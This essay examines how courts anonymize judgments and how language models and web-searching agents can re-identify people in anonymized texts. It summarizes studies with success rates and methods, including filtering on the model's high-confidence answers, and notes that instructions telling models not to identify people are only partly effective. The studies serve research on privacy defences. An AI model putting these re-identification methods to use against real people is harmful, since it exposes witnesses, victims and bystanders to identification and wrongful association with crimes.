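Where courts publish names by default, the neighbour in the custody case is named in the judgment unless somebody asks for protection or a rule applies. A witness who isn't a party may not know that protection is available. Courts that remove names by default publish the neighbour's name only if a clerk or a program misses it. This protects many people who would never have asked, but it takes work on every judgment and hides information that readers sometimes need, such as a party's connection to the judge.

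Some exceptions cover a whole class of cases. Quebec's family judgments appear under the heading "Droit de la famille" and a number, without the parents' names. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a rape victim's identity. The offence doesn't cover printing a judgment of a High Court or the Supreme Court, but the Supreme Court has told judges to leave the victim's name out. *Open Justice, Informational Privacy And Judicial Anonymisation* (Prashanth and Mohan, 2026) still describes the wider Indian framework as "emerging".

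### American courts leave it to the filer

In US federal courts, whoever files a document must remove the protected details. Rule 5.2 covers civil cases and Rule 49.1 covers criminal ones. Both allow a filing to include only part of certain details: a child's initials, the year of a birth, and the last four digits of a social security or bank account number. In criminal cases, a filing may give only the city and state of a home address. A lawyer who needs the full details can file a complete copy under seal, or a sealed list that matches each replacement to the original.

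Under the committee note to Rule 5.2, which PACER reproduces, the clerk need not review filings for compliance, and the lawyer and the person filing are responsible for it. In *Privacy Protections Under the Federal Rules*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California warns filers to remove personal identifiers because every filing will be on the internet.

Some clerks check filings for personal identifiers anyway. In the Northern District of New York, they contact the lawyer if they notice one in a pleading, a document that sets out one side's case. They describe this review as cursory in *Protecting Personal Identifiers Within Court Filed Documents*, a notice from the local federal bar association (NDNY-FCBA). They don't review attachments, and they tell filers not to rely on the clerks' review. Leaving out attachments is a serious gap because Ardia and Klinefelter found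 sensitive information about as often in appendices as in briefs.

Rule 49.1 also exempts the official record of a state-court proceeding, arrest and search warrants, and charging documents and their supporting affidavits from redaction. If a prosecutor filed the official record of the custody case in a later federal prosecution of the father, the child's full name could go online with it unless the judge ordered otherwise. People can also lose protection by accident, because anyone who files their own birth date without redacting or sealing it waives the rule's protection for that information. A mother without a lawyer could do this on a form, though she couldn't waive her child's protection this way.

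Ardia would also leave this duty with lawyers and litigants. This is practical because the person writing a document knows best which details it needs. But lawyers work for their clients, not for third parties like the neighbour. A lawyer who leaves the neighbour's address in an exhibit harms the neighbour, and the clerk won't notice.

Under one reading of the First Amendment, American courts couldn't adopt the German or French default of removing names, because a judge would have to weigh each case separately. The federal rules already come close to a blanket restriction on children's names, though a judge can order otherwise.

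### Pseudonyms for children

The U.S. federal judiciary is considering whether initials protect children well enough. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked the committee on criminal rules to require pseudonyms for minors in all public filings. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, would require them in civil, criminal and bankruptcy cases. It would also make filers in civil and criminal cases remove the entire social security number. That change grew out of suggestions from Senator Ron Wyden in 2022 and from the Justice Department. The new text would also make explicit that the duty to redact covers exhibits and attachments.

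The amendments are still proposals. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, and anyone who wants to testify must ask by December 8, 2026. The committees may then revise or withdraw the amendments. If the committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court all approve them, and Congress doesn't intervene, the new rules will take effect on December 1, 2028. Until then, filers may still use initials.

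The committee recommends gender-neutral pseudonyms where feasible, because a child's sex, combined with other information in the filing, can make it easier to identify the child. It hasn't decided what should happen when the child grows up. The draft rule doesn't address this, and the accompanying staff memorandum invites comments on whether the rule should or whether judges should decide case by case.

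A pseudonym helps most when the rest of the document doesn't identify the family. In the custody case, both parents' names are at the top of every page, so the reader already knows the child's surname. Initials would also reveal the first letter of the child's first name. A pseudonym would hide that letter, but anyone who knew the parents would still know which child the document was about. A pseudonym would protect the child more in the prosecution of a stranger, where the rest of the file need not reveal the child's surname.

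The same package of amendments would let people without lawyers file electronically unless a court order or local rule prevents it. Committee members raised privacy among other concerns when they discussed this in 2022 and 2023. The change may expose little additional personal information, since clerks already upload paper filings to the electronic system. But a clerk who scans a paper form could see a child's name on it.

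A stricter rule for appeals has stalled. The committee on appellate rules wanted filers to redact some material that the trial-court rules don't require them to redact. The Justice Department objected to the cost and difficulty of redacting appendices, and the committee sent the idea back for study. The changes for children would still apply to appeals, because the existing appellate rule adopts whatever the trial-court rules require.

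### France publishes judgments without the parties' names

France wants to put every public judgment online, and it relies on anonymization to make that acceptable. The Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal matters, began with its own decisions in 2021, added civil appeals in 2022 and then worked through the lower courts, according to AHJUCAF's *La numérisation et l'anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), the slides from its presentation to court officials from other French-speaking countries in Dakar. In April 2025, when it gave the presentation, the court planned to begin on criminal judgments from trial and appeal courts in 2026, limited to final decisions given in public.

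French officials call the removal of names from judgments "pseudonymization" or partial anonymization, because the text stays readable and the original still exists. At a minimum, the law requires the removal of the first names and surnames of all private individuals, whether they are parties or third parties such as witnesses. The judge who decided the case can order further removals if the remaining text would endanger the safety or privacy of these individuals or the people around them.

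The Cour de cassation advises judges on what else to remove, and they generally follow its advice. Judges usually remove addresses and identification numbers in every kind of case. In the most sensitive cases, the court recommends also removing company names and dates of birth, marriage and death. If the hearing took place in private, it recommends publishing only the ruling, without the reasons. In a custody case, a reader then learns that the judge awarded custody to one parent but not why. This protects the child very well, but it withholds the reasons readers would need to assess the judge.

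Anyone with an interest can ask the court at any time to remove more details or restore details it has removed. A judge of the Cour de cassation decides, and the applicant has two months to appeal to the court's president. The neighbour could use this procedure to have an identifying occupation or village removed.

### Judges' names, and the ban on profiling them

French judgments normally name the judges, clerks and lawyers. The president of the court can have a judge's or clerk's name removed for safety or privacy, but this is rare. Since March 2019, the law has prohibited anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Violations carry the same penalties as serious data protection offences, up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

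A French reader may know who decided a case and criticise the decision, but a company may not use judges' names to compare how often two judges grant bail. This limit would have puzzled Bentham, who wanted publicity so that people could assess judges. Its supporters worry that litigants would seek out favourable judges, or that crude statistics would put pressure on judges. But the same statistics could also reveal a biased judge. Researchers can still compare courts or types of case if they don't use judges' identities.

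The wording covers effects as well as purposes, so it could apply to a chatbot. If a model trained on French judgments generates a statement for a user that a named judge tends to favour landlords, its developer may have reused the judge's identity with the effect of evaluating that judge, even if nobody at the company planned for such questions. The developer could reply that it built a general tool and that the user made the comparison. That defence is more persuasive if the model only summarised individual cases.

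Some French politicians wanted to remove judges' names altogether. *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025) presented a working group's proposals for changing the open data system. In November 2025, slides from the Council of Europe (2025) still listed the masking of judges' and companies' names as a matter for further thought. Article 10 of a criminal justice bill then proposed removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from all judgments online. According to the Assemblée nationale's papers on the bill, the Senate took lawyers out of the proposal because it thought their situation was different from that of judges and clerks.

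On June 23, 2026, the National Assembly adopted an amendment deleting Article 10 from the bill. In *Amendement N° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued that readers need to know who took part in a case to understand how the courts work. They also feared that well-funded companies would build their own databases or reconstruct the missing names, while citizens and independent researchers would lose access. The second argument is weaker because Article 10 would have applied to the copies that courts give to third parties as well as to the online versions. This would have cut off an obvious source of names for private databases, though it couldn't have removed names from databases that already existed.

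### From a named paragraph to an anonymized one

Take a made-up paragraph from a judgment about a family like the one in the custody case:

> On 3 March 2021 Paul Harte struck Nina Harte in their flat above the only bakery in Dunmere. Ruth Baker, a retired midwife who lived next door, heard shouting. Baker told the court that Harte had apologised to her the next morning.

The first step is to find the names. Most software uses named entity recognition, which labels the words in a text that refer to people, places and organisations. "Paul Harte" is easy to label, but "Baker" at the start of a sentence is harder because it could be an occupation, and any word there would have a capital letter. ANOPPI, a tool for Finnish legal texts, therefore combines handwritten rules, machine learning and lists of known names, according to *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*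 (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025). It is semi-automatic, so a person completes the work. For German court decisions, researchers have proposed neural networks that detect sensitive passages. Swiss researchers have built a system for scanned images of Federal Supreme Court rulings, which has to locate the words on the page before it can hide them.

Next, the software must link the mentions of each person. "Ruth Baker" and "Baker" are the same woman, so they need the same replacement. "Harte" in the last sentence could be either spouse. The context points to Paul, but if the software linked the name to Nina, the published judgment would wrongly show the victim apologising for the assault. No private information would leak, so a test that only counts missed names would not detect the error. ANOPPI assigns each person an identifier to keep the replacements consistent. Deußer and colleagues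 also describe PSILENCE, a tool for international arbitration documents that resolves which expressions refer to the same person or company.

Only then can the court choose the replacements. The three common kinds give these results:

| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| Initials | On 3 March 2021 P.H. struck N.H. in their flat above the only bakery in D. R.B., a retired midwife who lived next door, heard shouting. R.B. told the court that P.H. had apologised to her the next morning. |
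| Blanks | On 3 March 2021 ____ struck ____ in their flat above the only bakery in ____. ____, a retired midwife who lived next door, heard shouting. ____ told the court that ____ had apologised to her the next morning. |
| Invented names | On 3 March 2021 Mark Tolland struck Lucy Tolland in their flat above the only bakery in Westry. Helen Crewe, a retired midwife who lived next door, heard shouting. Crewe told the court that Tolland had apologised to her the next morning. |

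Initials let readers tell people apart, but they also reveal part of each name. Someone who already suspects that the witness is Ruth Baker will be more confident after seeing "R.B." Swiss and Finnish courts avoid this by using letters unrelated to the names, calling the first person A and the next B. Blanks reveal the least about the names, but here the reader can't tell who hit whom or who apologised. In a judgment with a dozen witnesses, blanks would make the reasoning impossible to follow.

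Invented names are the easiest to read. They can also keep the ambiguity of the original, since "Tolland" could be either spouse just as "Harte" could. But there may be a real Mark Tolland, and a reader who doesn't know that the court changed the names could take him for a violent husband. A language model trained on the text could make the same mistake, because nothing in the sentence marks the name as invented. Since 2023, the EU Court of Justice has reduced this risk by giving cases computer-generated names that in principle match no existing name.

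Invented names also make the software's mistakes harder to see. If the software misses the second "Baker" in a judgment where other names are blanked out, a proofreader will probably catch it. But if the other names have been replaced with invented ones like Tolland and Crewe, "Baker" looks like another invented name. A stranger reading the judgment wouldn't know the name was real either, which gives some protection, though not from anyone who lives in the town.

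None of the three versions removes the indirect identifiers, the details that make jigsaw identification possible. Dunmere has one bakery, and probably only one retired midwife lived next door to the flat above it. A court could change the date to "early 2021", remove the bakery and call the witness "a neighbour". It should do this carefully. If the judge trusted the witness's account of an injury because she had been a midwife, removing her occupation removes part of the reasoning. Deußer and colleagues summarise tests of language models on anonymized Swiss rulings, in which the risk of re-identification was low where the court had done this work well.

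Software can also remove too much. A judgment is of little use to a lawyer without the name of the statute it applies. The tests in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) include an instruction not to replace the names of laws, conventions and standard legal instruments unless the place or jurisdiction would help identify someone.

At the Cour de cassation, an in-house AI model marks the details to remove. As a last step, staff check its work in Label, a program also built in-house. They review only the most important and most sensitive decisions, along with a small random selection of the others. The court's slides for AHJUCAF don't include a figure for how many names the model misses, which is the figure one would want before extending the system to criminal cases.

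### How much the software misses

Researchers measure these tools mainly by recall, the share of details needing removal that a tool removes. If a court's judgments contain 100,000 mentions of names that need removal, a tool with 99% recall leaves 1,000 of them exposed.

The number of people this affects depends on which mentions the tool misses. Suppose each person's name appears ten times, so the 100,000 mentions belong to 10,000 people. If the misses are random, the tool has a 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, chance of removing all ten mentions of a person, and about 956 people remain named at least once. If the tool instead misses every mention of a few unusual names, the same 1,000 misses expose only 100 people. Real tools probably fall between the two. To expose no more than 1% of people when misses are random, a court would need a tool that catches about 99.9% of mentions.

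However, a tool that relies on lists of known names will do worst on names that are rare in that country, which immigrants are more likely to have. The 100 people in the second case could therefore include many immigrants, and an average over all the names wouldn't show this.

*RAT-Bench* (2026) tests tools on texts about 100 profiles. Instead of counting mentions one by one, it checks whether an attacker who could work out a detail from the original text can still do so afterwards, so a tool fails if it misses a single mention. Most tools had high recall on plainly written names and addresses, although some removed only some mentions of a name, or removed the city but left the full address. Recall fell sharply for tools based on named entity recognition when the texts gave details less directly, for example by spelling out a name. Tools built on large language models often stayed near-perfect.

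That weakness matters especially for court records, because American witnesses often spell their names aloud when they begin to testify, and the transcript records the letters. A tool might replace every "Baker" in a transcript but leave "B-A-K-E-R" where the witness spelled it.

Language models are therefore attractive to courts, but sending unredacted judgments to an outside company discloses the names to that company. A court can avoid this by running the model on its own computers. Deußer and colleagues describe how to train a small model to imitate a large one's anonymization, so that it works on modest hardware. They also report less encouraging results than *RAT-Bench* does for general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. The models could remove identifying passages and keep the text fluent, but had trouble being consistent and complete. That assessment is based on studies of GPT-3.5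 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

The standard test for anonymizing legal texts is the Text Anonymization Benchmark, which Pilán and colleagues published in 2022. It consists of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights in which people have marked the sensitive details. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* uses it to score a tool by the share of marked details that no longer appear anywhere in the tool's output. A tool that removes a name nine times but leaves it the tenth therefore gets no credit for that name. But the score gives a surname and the date of a hearing the same weight, so a tool that missed only names could do far more harm than one that missed only dates, even if both scored 95%.

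Deußer and colleagues describe INCOGNITUS, a platform for medical notes with an option that guarantees 100% recall by replacing every word with another of similar meaning. These changes may be tolerable for some medical research, but they would be unsuitable for judgments because lawyers argue about the exact words.

Unlike researchers with a benchmark, a court that publishes its own judgments knows the real names and can search for them. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025) used this method to check language-model summaries of court decisions after software had anonymized them. The team searched every summary for the defendant's full name and identity number, taken from the data accompanying each decision, and allowed for small differences in spelling. They also read a random 5% of the summaries (542) and found nothing that identified anyone.

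This is a good result, but a sample of that size can't rule out some failures. If 0.55% of all the summaries had contained an identifying detail, the readers would have had a 5% chance of finding none in 542. In the full set of about 10,800, that would be around 60 summaries. The automatic search would probably have caught any defendants identified in them, but it couldn't have caught witnesses, because the accompanying data named only the defendant. To protect witnesses as well, a court would have to keep a confidential list of everyone named in each judgment and run the same search for all of them before publication.

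## Can models identify people in anonymized judgments?

The details left in a judgment can identify someone even after every name is removed. Law students with a search engine have partly de-anonymized German judgments in about half an hour each. Language models did badly at this in 2023, but newer models that search the web can identify many people from other kinds of anonymized text. None of the studies below tested such a model on a court's anonymized judgments with access to the open web, so we have to estimate the risk from related evidence.

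### From 100,000 people to one

Suppose an anonymized judgment describes a witness as a woman in her forties who drives a bus in a town of 100,000 people. About half the residents are women. If one resident in ten is in that age band and one in 500 drives a bus, the description fits about

100,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/500 = 10 people.

Researchers call this group the anonymity set. The judgment also mentions that she saw an assault at the bus station on a particular Friday. If a local news report names the driver who called the police that evening, combining the report with the judgment leaves only one person in the set, a process called jigsaw identification.

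The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, which they rarely are. Most bus drivers are men, so the number of women who match is probably below ten. If she were a midwife, and midwives were equally common, her sex would rule out almost nobody and about 20 people would remain. A clerk who checks a judgment one detail at a time can easily miss that the details together could identify someone, and can't know what a newspaper will print next year.

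### Law students and German judgments

Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, gave 54 law students a set of 50 judgments and asked them to undo as much of the anonymization as they could. The students were 22 on average and had little experience with this kind of work. They had up to 35 minutes for each judgment and could use the open internet, but had no money for paid sources. The researchers chose the judgments from about 356,000 on the websites of the German states. They excluded the federal courts, whose cases attract a lot of press, and adjusted the selection to include every common method of anonymization, so the results don't show how often people can be identified in German judgments in general.

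The 50 judgments contained 484 anonymized items, including names, cities, streets and web addresses. Students reported confident answers for 184 of them, or 38%. The researchers didn't have the original judgments, so two researchers looked for public evidence and found enough to check 120 of the 184. Because several students worked on each judgment, they reported 379 confident answers in all. The researchers could check 294 of these, and 262 were right.

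The recovered items included cities as well as people's names. Based on the published percentages, the students recovered a private individual's name about once in every 13 opportunities and a city about once in five. They would have found more with more time, since they attempted fewer than half of the items and complained about the time limit.

Initials protected people least, accounting for 23% of the opportunities to identify someone but 45% of the confirmed answers. Judgments written from the first draft with "the claimant" in place of a name accounted for 23% of the opportunities and 12% of the confirmed answers. Some German courts, however, have dismissed complaints about poor anonymization, holding that initials are enough.

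About half of the confirmations relied on a detail the court had left in that fitted only one person. For example, a judgment might say that an athlete came fifth at a named tournament, or give the title of a book that one of the parties had written. Other answers came from knowing the law. If a court's district contains only one city beginning with B, a reader who knows the district can identify "the city of B." Courts also made mistakes, such as missing one instance of a name or anonymizing a case differently from the court below. News sites accounted for 23% of the sources the students reported, and people's own web pages for 21%.

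An average attempt took 33 minutes and cost €7, with about 16 minutes spent on search engines and other websites. One student found 45% of what any of them could confirm in a judgment, and four students found 95%, which would cost €28. EU law treats a text as anonymous if identifying someone would take unreasonable time, cost and labour. Deuber and colleagues argue that their students' effort was close to the minimum, and that if even this were unreasonable, almost any text would count as anonymous. Their argument is persuasive for the items the students recovered, but a court would still have to decide what effort is reasonable in a particular case.

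### The Swiss test of 2023

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could name the people in anonymized rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They worked with the court because only it knew the right answers. In the previous decade, at least 18 convicted people in Switzerland had asked to change their names after someone re-identified them.

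In the main test, which used 7,673 rulings from 2019, two small models trained on legal text identified the same person, and no model identified anyone else. Most of the other guesses were words from the ruling or not names. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, received only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. It replied each time that the person's name was not in the text.

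The researchers also collected seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by combining newspaper articles. They gathered about 100 articles on each case and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. Without the articles, no model named anybody. When software gave the models the five most relevant passages for each ruling, GPT-3.5 identified four of the seven people and GPT-4 identified five, although each gave a full name only once. Both missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

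For a larger test with known answers, they took 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and masked the names. The models saw the first 1,000 characters and had five guesses:

| Model | Any part of the name correct | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 0.46 |
| mT0, the best freely available model | 37% | 0.31 |

The first measure is lenient, because "Max Orwell" counts as a match for "George Orwell". The weighted score is 0.35 times that measure plus 0.65 times the share of correct surnames, so GPT-4 got about 62% of the surnames right. Models did better if they were larger, were trained to follow instructions, or saw more of the text. Paraphrasing the biographies lowered the scores only slightly, so the models were not just recognising familiar sentences.

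Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was, for the time being, minimal in the vast majority of cases. Deußer and colleagues still cited this as the current position in August 2025. The finding was weaker than it sounded, because nobody knew how many of the 7,673 people were identifiable at all, the study hardly tested the best model, and no model could search the web. The seven linked cases better indicated what would come next, because GPT-4 could already combine news reports with a ruling once somebody had found the reports. Today's models can find them without help. Nyffenegger and colleagues had warned that retrieval would raise the risk, and they urged courts to test their judgments regularly before publication.

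Ochs and Habernal (2026) object in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* that the seven names were already in the newspapers, so anonymization could not have kept them private. They are right that the result doesn't expose a fault in the court's software. But a newspaper may report only a name and a sentence, while the judgment describes an illness, a debt or a marriage. Matching the two links these details to a named person, which the court was trying to prevent.

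### Reasoning without the missing facts

Two studies tested whether the masked text in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights could be recovered with different amounts of background knowledge. In both, software searched a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model then filled in the blanks one at a time.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, had a second model identify the person in each judgment from a list of the 127 people in the test. Using the masked text alone, the model placed the right person among its top ten choices for 28% of the judgments, compared with 8% for random picks. Legal summaries and other background documents raised this only to about a third. When these included the original judgment, it rose to about 60%.

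Later that year, Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They varied the order in which it filled the blanks, so that an easy answer could serve as a clue to a harder one, and combined several runs by weighted voting. These are the shares of blanks that the combined runs restored exactly:

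| | General background | Original judgment available |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other direct identifiers, ordinary model | 6.9% | 76.9% |
| The same, reasoning model | 6.6% | 81.5% |
| Indirect identifiers, ordinary model | 15.2% | 46.3% |
| The same, reasoning model | 16.2% | 55.2% |

Reasoning helped when the answer was in the collection, but it made almost no difference to identifying names when the answer wasn't there. The model was small, with 4 billion parameters, but even a larger one couldn't deduce an ordinary surname from a judgment that contains no trace of it, and would need to have memorized the name or find it elsewhere.

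The test with the original judgment is relevant when a court anonymizes a judgment after publication, because software can match the new version with an old copy and restore the names.

Ochs and Habernal suspect that even the low figures in such studies are too high, because the original Strasbourg judgments are online and a model may have memorized them. They instead tested an open model from OpenAI on 28 Czech court notices from 2018, whose web addresses the courts had listed for no more than a month. With three guesses for each of 805 masked items, the model recovered 5.5% of the items and under 1% of the personal names, and the names only because the masking software had missed one mention. These results are reassuring about a model's ability to guess masked details, but the example notice in the paper tells someone to collect a letter and describes almost no events. The model also had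 no web search.

### Agents that search the web

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can take several steps by themselves, such as searching, reading the results and searching again. The first test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A second test used interviews that Anthropic had published without names. The agent identified nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and gave two other answers that seemed to be wrong.

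Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their AI agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would, but did in minutes what could take a person hours. Putting court records online similarly reduced the time needed to search them.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports a larger test in which the people's identities were known. Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews around facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then tried 15 combinations of models and settings, including a model released in July 2026. The best five combinations identified 47 to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, identified 15 to 28% without search, from what they had learned in training.

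The models with search had the most trouble finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the most successful setup found the name for only 53% of the interviews. The models' confidence ratings were fairly reliable. In six of the setups with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high confidence. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can therefore discard most of the wrong ones by keeping only the high-confidence names.

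Wen and Li then ran standard masking software on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Such software detects names, but an ordinary phrase that combines someone's role, project and dates can be just as distinctive.

These rates are high partly because of whom the researchers chose. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true rate may be higher because they had no list of right answers, but it is probably far below 48%.

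### How far this applies to judgments

Judgments contain much of the information these agents need. Judges set out dates, places, occupations and injuries in order, usually more carefully than people do in forum posts. The events are often unusual enough for a newspaper to have covered them. The German students relied most on news sites and personal pages, which a search agent can read too. I expect a current agent would do at least as well as one student on the same 50 judgments. It would also be easier to use on a large scale. At 33 minutes per judgment, students would need about 5,500 hours for 10,000 judgments, whereas an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once.

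The success rates may not apply to court judgments. The forum users and the people behind the artificial interviews had all put themselves online under their own names, and the texts mostly described their work. The neighbour in the custody case may not appear on any page that mentions the same facts as the judgment. If so, a better model won't help much, because it has nothing to find. The results without search are the least likely to apply to her, since models memorize little about people who appear on only a page or two. The people most at risk are probably defendants in widely reported crimes, and doctors, expert witnesses and athletes whose careers are documented online.

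The parent at the child's school may know the neighbour's occupation and street, and could recognise her in the judgment without needing a web page. An AI system could make the judgment easier to come across. Lermen and colleagues also matched whole sets of profiles with each other. They linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, with only 1% of the links wrong, while an older method linked 0.1% of the accounts. By analogy, an employer could compare a job applicant's career with a database of anonymized judgments. These studies didn't test this, but it would work even without newspaper coverage of the case.

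Wrong answers would be more harmful here than in a study of forum users, because they could link a stranger to a crime. They also make up a larger share of all answers when few of the people are identifiable. Suppose a database holds 10,000 judgments and an agent could in principle identify someone in 500 of them. It names 300 of those people correctly and gets 25 wrong. If it also names somebody in 2% of the other 9,500 judgments, it produces another 190 wrong names. Of its 515 answers, 215 would be wrong, or 42%, even though it gave a wrong name in only about 2% of all the judgments.

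A careless chatbot user would probably believe the first answer, but a careful attacker would act only on the agent's most confident ones. In a simulation where only one account in 10,000 had a match, Lermen and colleagues' software still found about 9% of the matches while keeping nine out of ten answers correct.

### What defences cost

Courts can take some precautions against re-identification with little effort. Deuber and colleagues recommend that judges refer to people by their roles from the first draft, that courts never use real initials, and that every court hearing a case remove the same details. They also suggest that clerks work in pairs, with one anonymizing a judgment and the other briefly trying to identify the people in it. This would take staff time, but it should catch mistakes such as a name left in one place or a city that can be identified because it is the only one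 beginning with B.

Removing indirect details protects people better, but it can remove part of the judge's reasoning. A medical negligence case, for example, can depend on whether a doctor was a specialist in a particular field.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this trade-off on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews in which an agent had identified someone. They applied several defences and then tested the results with three models that could search the web. They also checked how much of the information useful to a researcher was still there. The ranges below are for the three models:

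| Defence | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with standard software | 26–40 | 96% |
| Asking a model once for an anonymous version | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strong | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, weak | 4–10 | 59% |

The last two rows use differential privacy, which adds measured randomness to limit what anyone can learn about the original. It is the only defence in the table with a mathematical guarantee. However, the strongest setting destroyed the content, and the weakest still left several people identifiable.

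AURA first uses a model with web search to list details that might identify the particular person, in addition to standard attributes such as age and occupation. It then rewrites the text until another model can no longer infer those attributes, and records which passages changed. Finally, it generates several replacements for those passages and picks one, putting privacy before usefulness. Human raters mostly found the results no harder to read than the originals, and considered 87% of the rewritten samples faithful in meaning. That rate may be acceptable for interview research but not for judgments, because lawyers can't rely on a text if one passage in eight may have changed in meaning.

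A court could use only the part of this method that marks passages likely to identify someone, and let a judge decide what to do with each one. Wen and Li used records of successful attacks to train a small model to find such passages. Blacking out the passages it marked, which made up 2.6% of the text, lowered the average success rate of attacks on their 143 interviews from 75% to 35%. Masking names lowered it only to 62%. A court can run a model of that size on its own computers.

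Replacing true details with plausible false ones gave almost the same result, 34%. But a court could hardly publish a judgment containing invented facts. Some models also attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person, and false details can match a real person who has nothing to do with the case.

Developers can tell their models not to identify people. In the same test, such an instruction cut the average success rate to 22%, a larger reduction than any change to the text achieved, but the effect ranged from complete to negligible depending on the model. Of the answers that withheld the name, 37% came from models that had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in some detail, which could be enough for a user to find the name. Nobody can enforce such an instruction on an open-weight model that someone runs at home. Lermen and colleagues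 doubt that developers can reliably detect misuse even on their own services, because each step of an attack looks like ordinary summarizing or searching.

The remaining option is to publish less. Ochs and Habernal cite legal research arguing that, on the strictest reading of EU data protection rules, a court can't publish a useful anonymized judgment at all, because it keeps the original and could link the two. German courts put only 2.3% of their decisions from the last decade on free official websites, according to Deuber and colleagues. Nyffenegger and colleagues suspected that fear of poor anonymization was part of the reason, and hoped that better testing would persuade courts to publish more. Withholding a judgment keeps search agents from identifying the people in it, but also prevents the public from checking the judge's reasoning.

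## Does a right to erasure reach a trained model?

Better anonymization comes too late for people whose names are already online, but they may still have a right to erasure, which lets them have their personal data deleted by law. In the EU, this right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law there, which has applied since 2018. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the right covers a language model's parameters. Courts have much more experience with cases about search engines, newspaper archives and websites that republish judgments, and lawyers arguing about models draw on those cases.

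### Search results and newspaper archives

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction to recover a man's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection regulator took no action against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered it to print the notices, but told Google to remove the links. The Court of Justice supported this approach in *Google Spain* (2014). It reasoned that a search for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. Justice Stevens had made much the same point about rap sheets 25 years earlier.

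This remedy, de-indexing, removes a page from the search results for a person's name but leaves the page online. A historian who searches for the auction can still find the notice. People with a role in public life may have to accept the links. The ruling still stands, and Google has since received well over a million de-indexing requests.

*GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019) applied the same law to reports of criminal cases. The four applicants included a man sentenced in France for sexual assaults on children and another whom magistrates had investigated over political party funding before dropping the case. The Court of Justice held that the EU's restrictions on criminal data bind a search engine, but only once somebody asks it to remove a link. The search engine must then consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it happened and whether the person has a public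 role. If a report describes an early stage of a case and no longer matches the person's legal position, the search engine may have to remove the link. Even if it may keep the link, it must arrange the results so that the current position comes first. The French Council of State decided the four complaints that December, and the test remains EU law.

*Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) went further, because it required a change to the article itself. In 1994 the newspaper *Le Soir* had named a doctor who caused a fatal road accident while drunk. He served his sentence, and a court later granted him rehabilitation, which under Belgian law clears a person's record. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online for free, and a search for his name brought up the article. The Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace the name with an X in the online version. The Grand Chamber of the European Court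 of Human Rights, whose judgments cannot be appealed, upheld the order by 12 votes to 5, partly because the original stayed intact in the paper archive. The dissenting judges preferred de-indexing, which leaves the archived text unchanged.

### Republished judgments

Canadian courts and the free legal database CanLII put judgments online but ask search engines not to index them by name. A Romanian website, Globe24h.com, copied the judgments, let Google index them and charged people who wanted theirs taken down quickly. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), Canada's Federal Court found that the site had violated Canadian privacy law. The court ordered the operator to remove the decisions containing personal information and help clear them from search engines, and it awarded A.T. C$5,000. The operator didn't defend the case, and the judgment still stands.

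The court's reasoning could matter to anyone who trains a model on Canadian judgments. Canadian law lets companies use personal information in public court records without consent, but only for purposes directly related to the reason the information is there. Courts publish judgments so that people can see how judges decide cases. Globe24h was an easy case because its purpose was to make money from people's embarrassment. A developer has a more respectable purpose, but teaching a chatbot to write also has little to do with scrutinizing judges.

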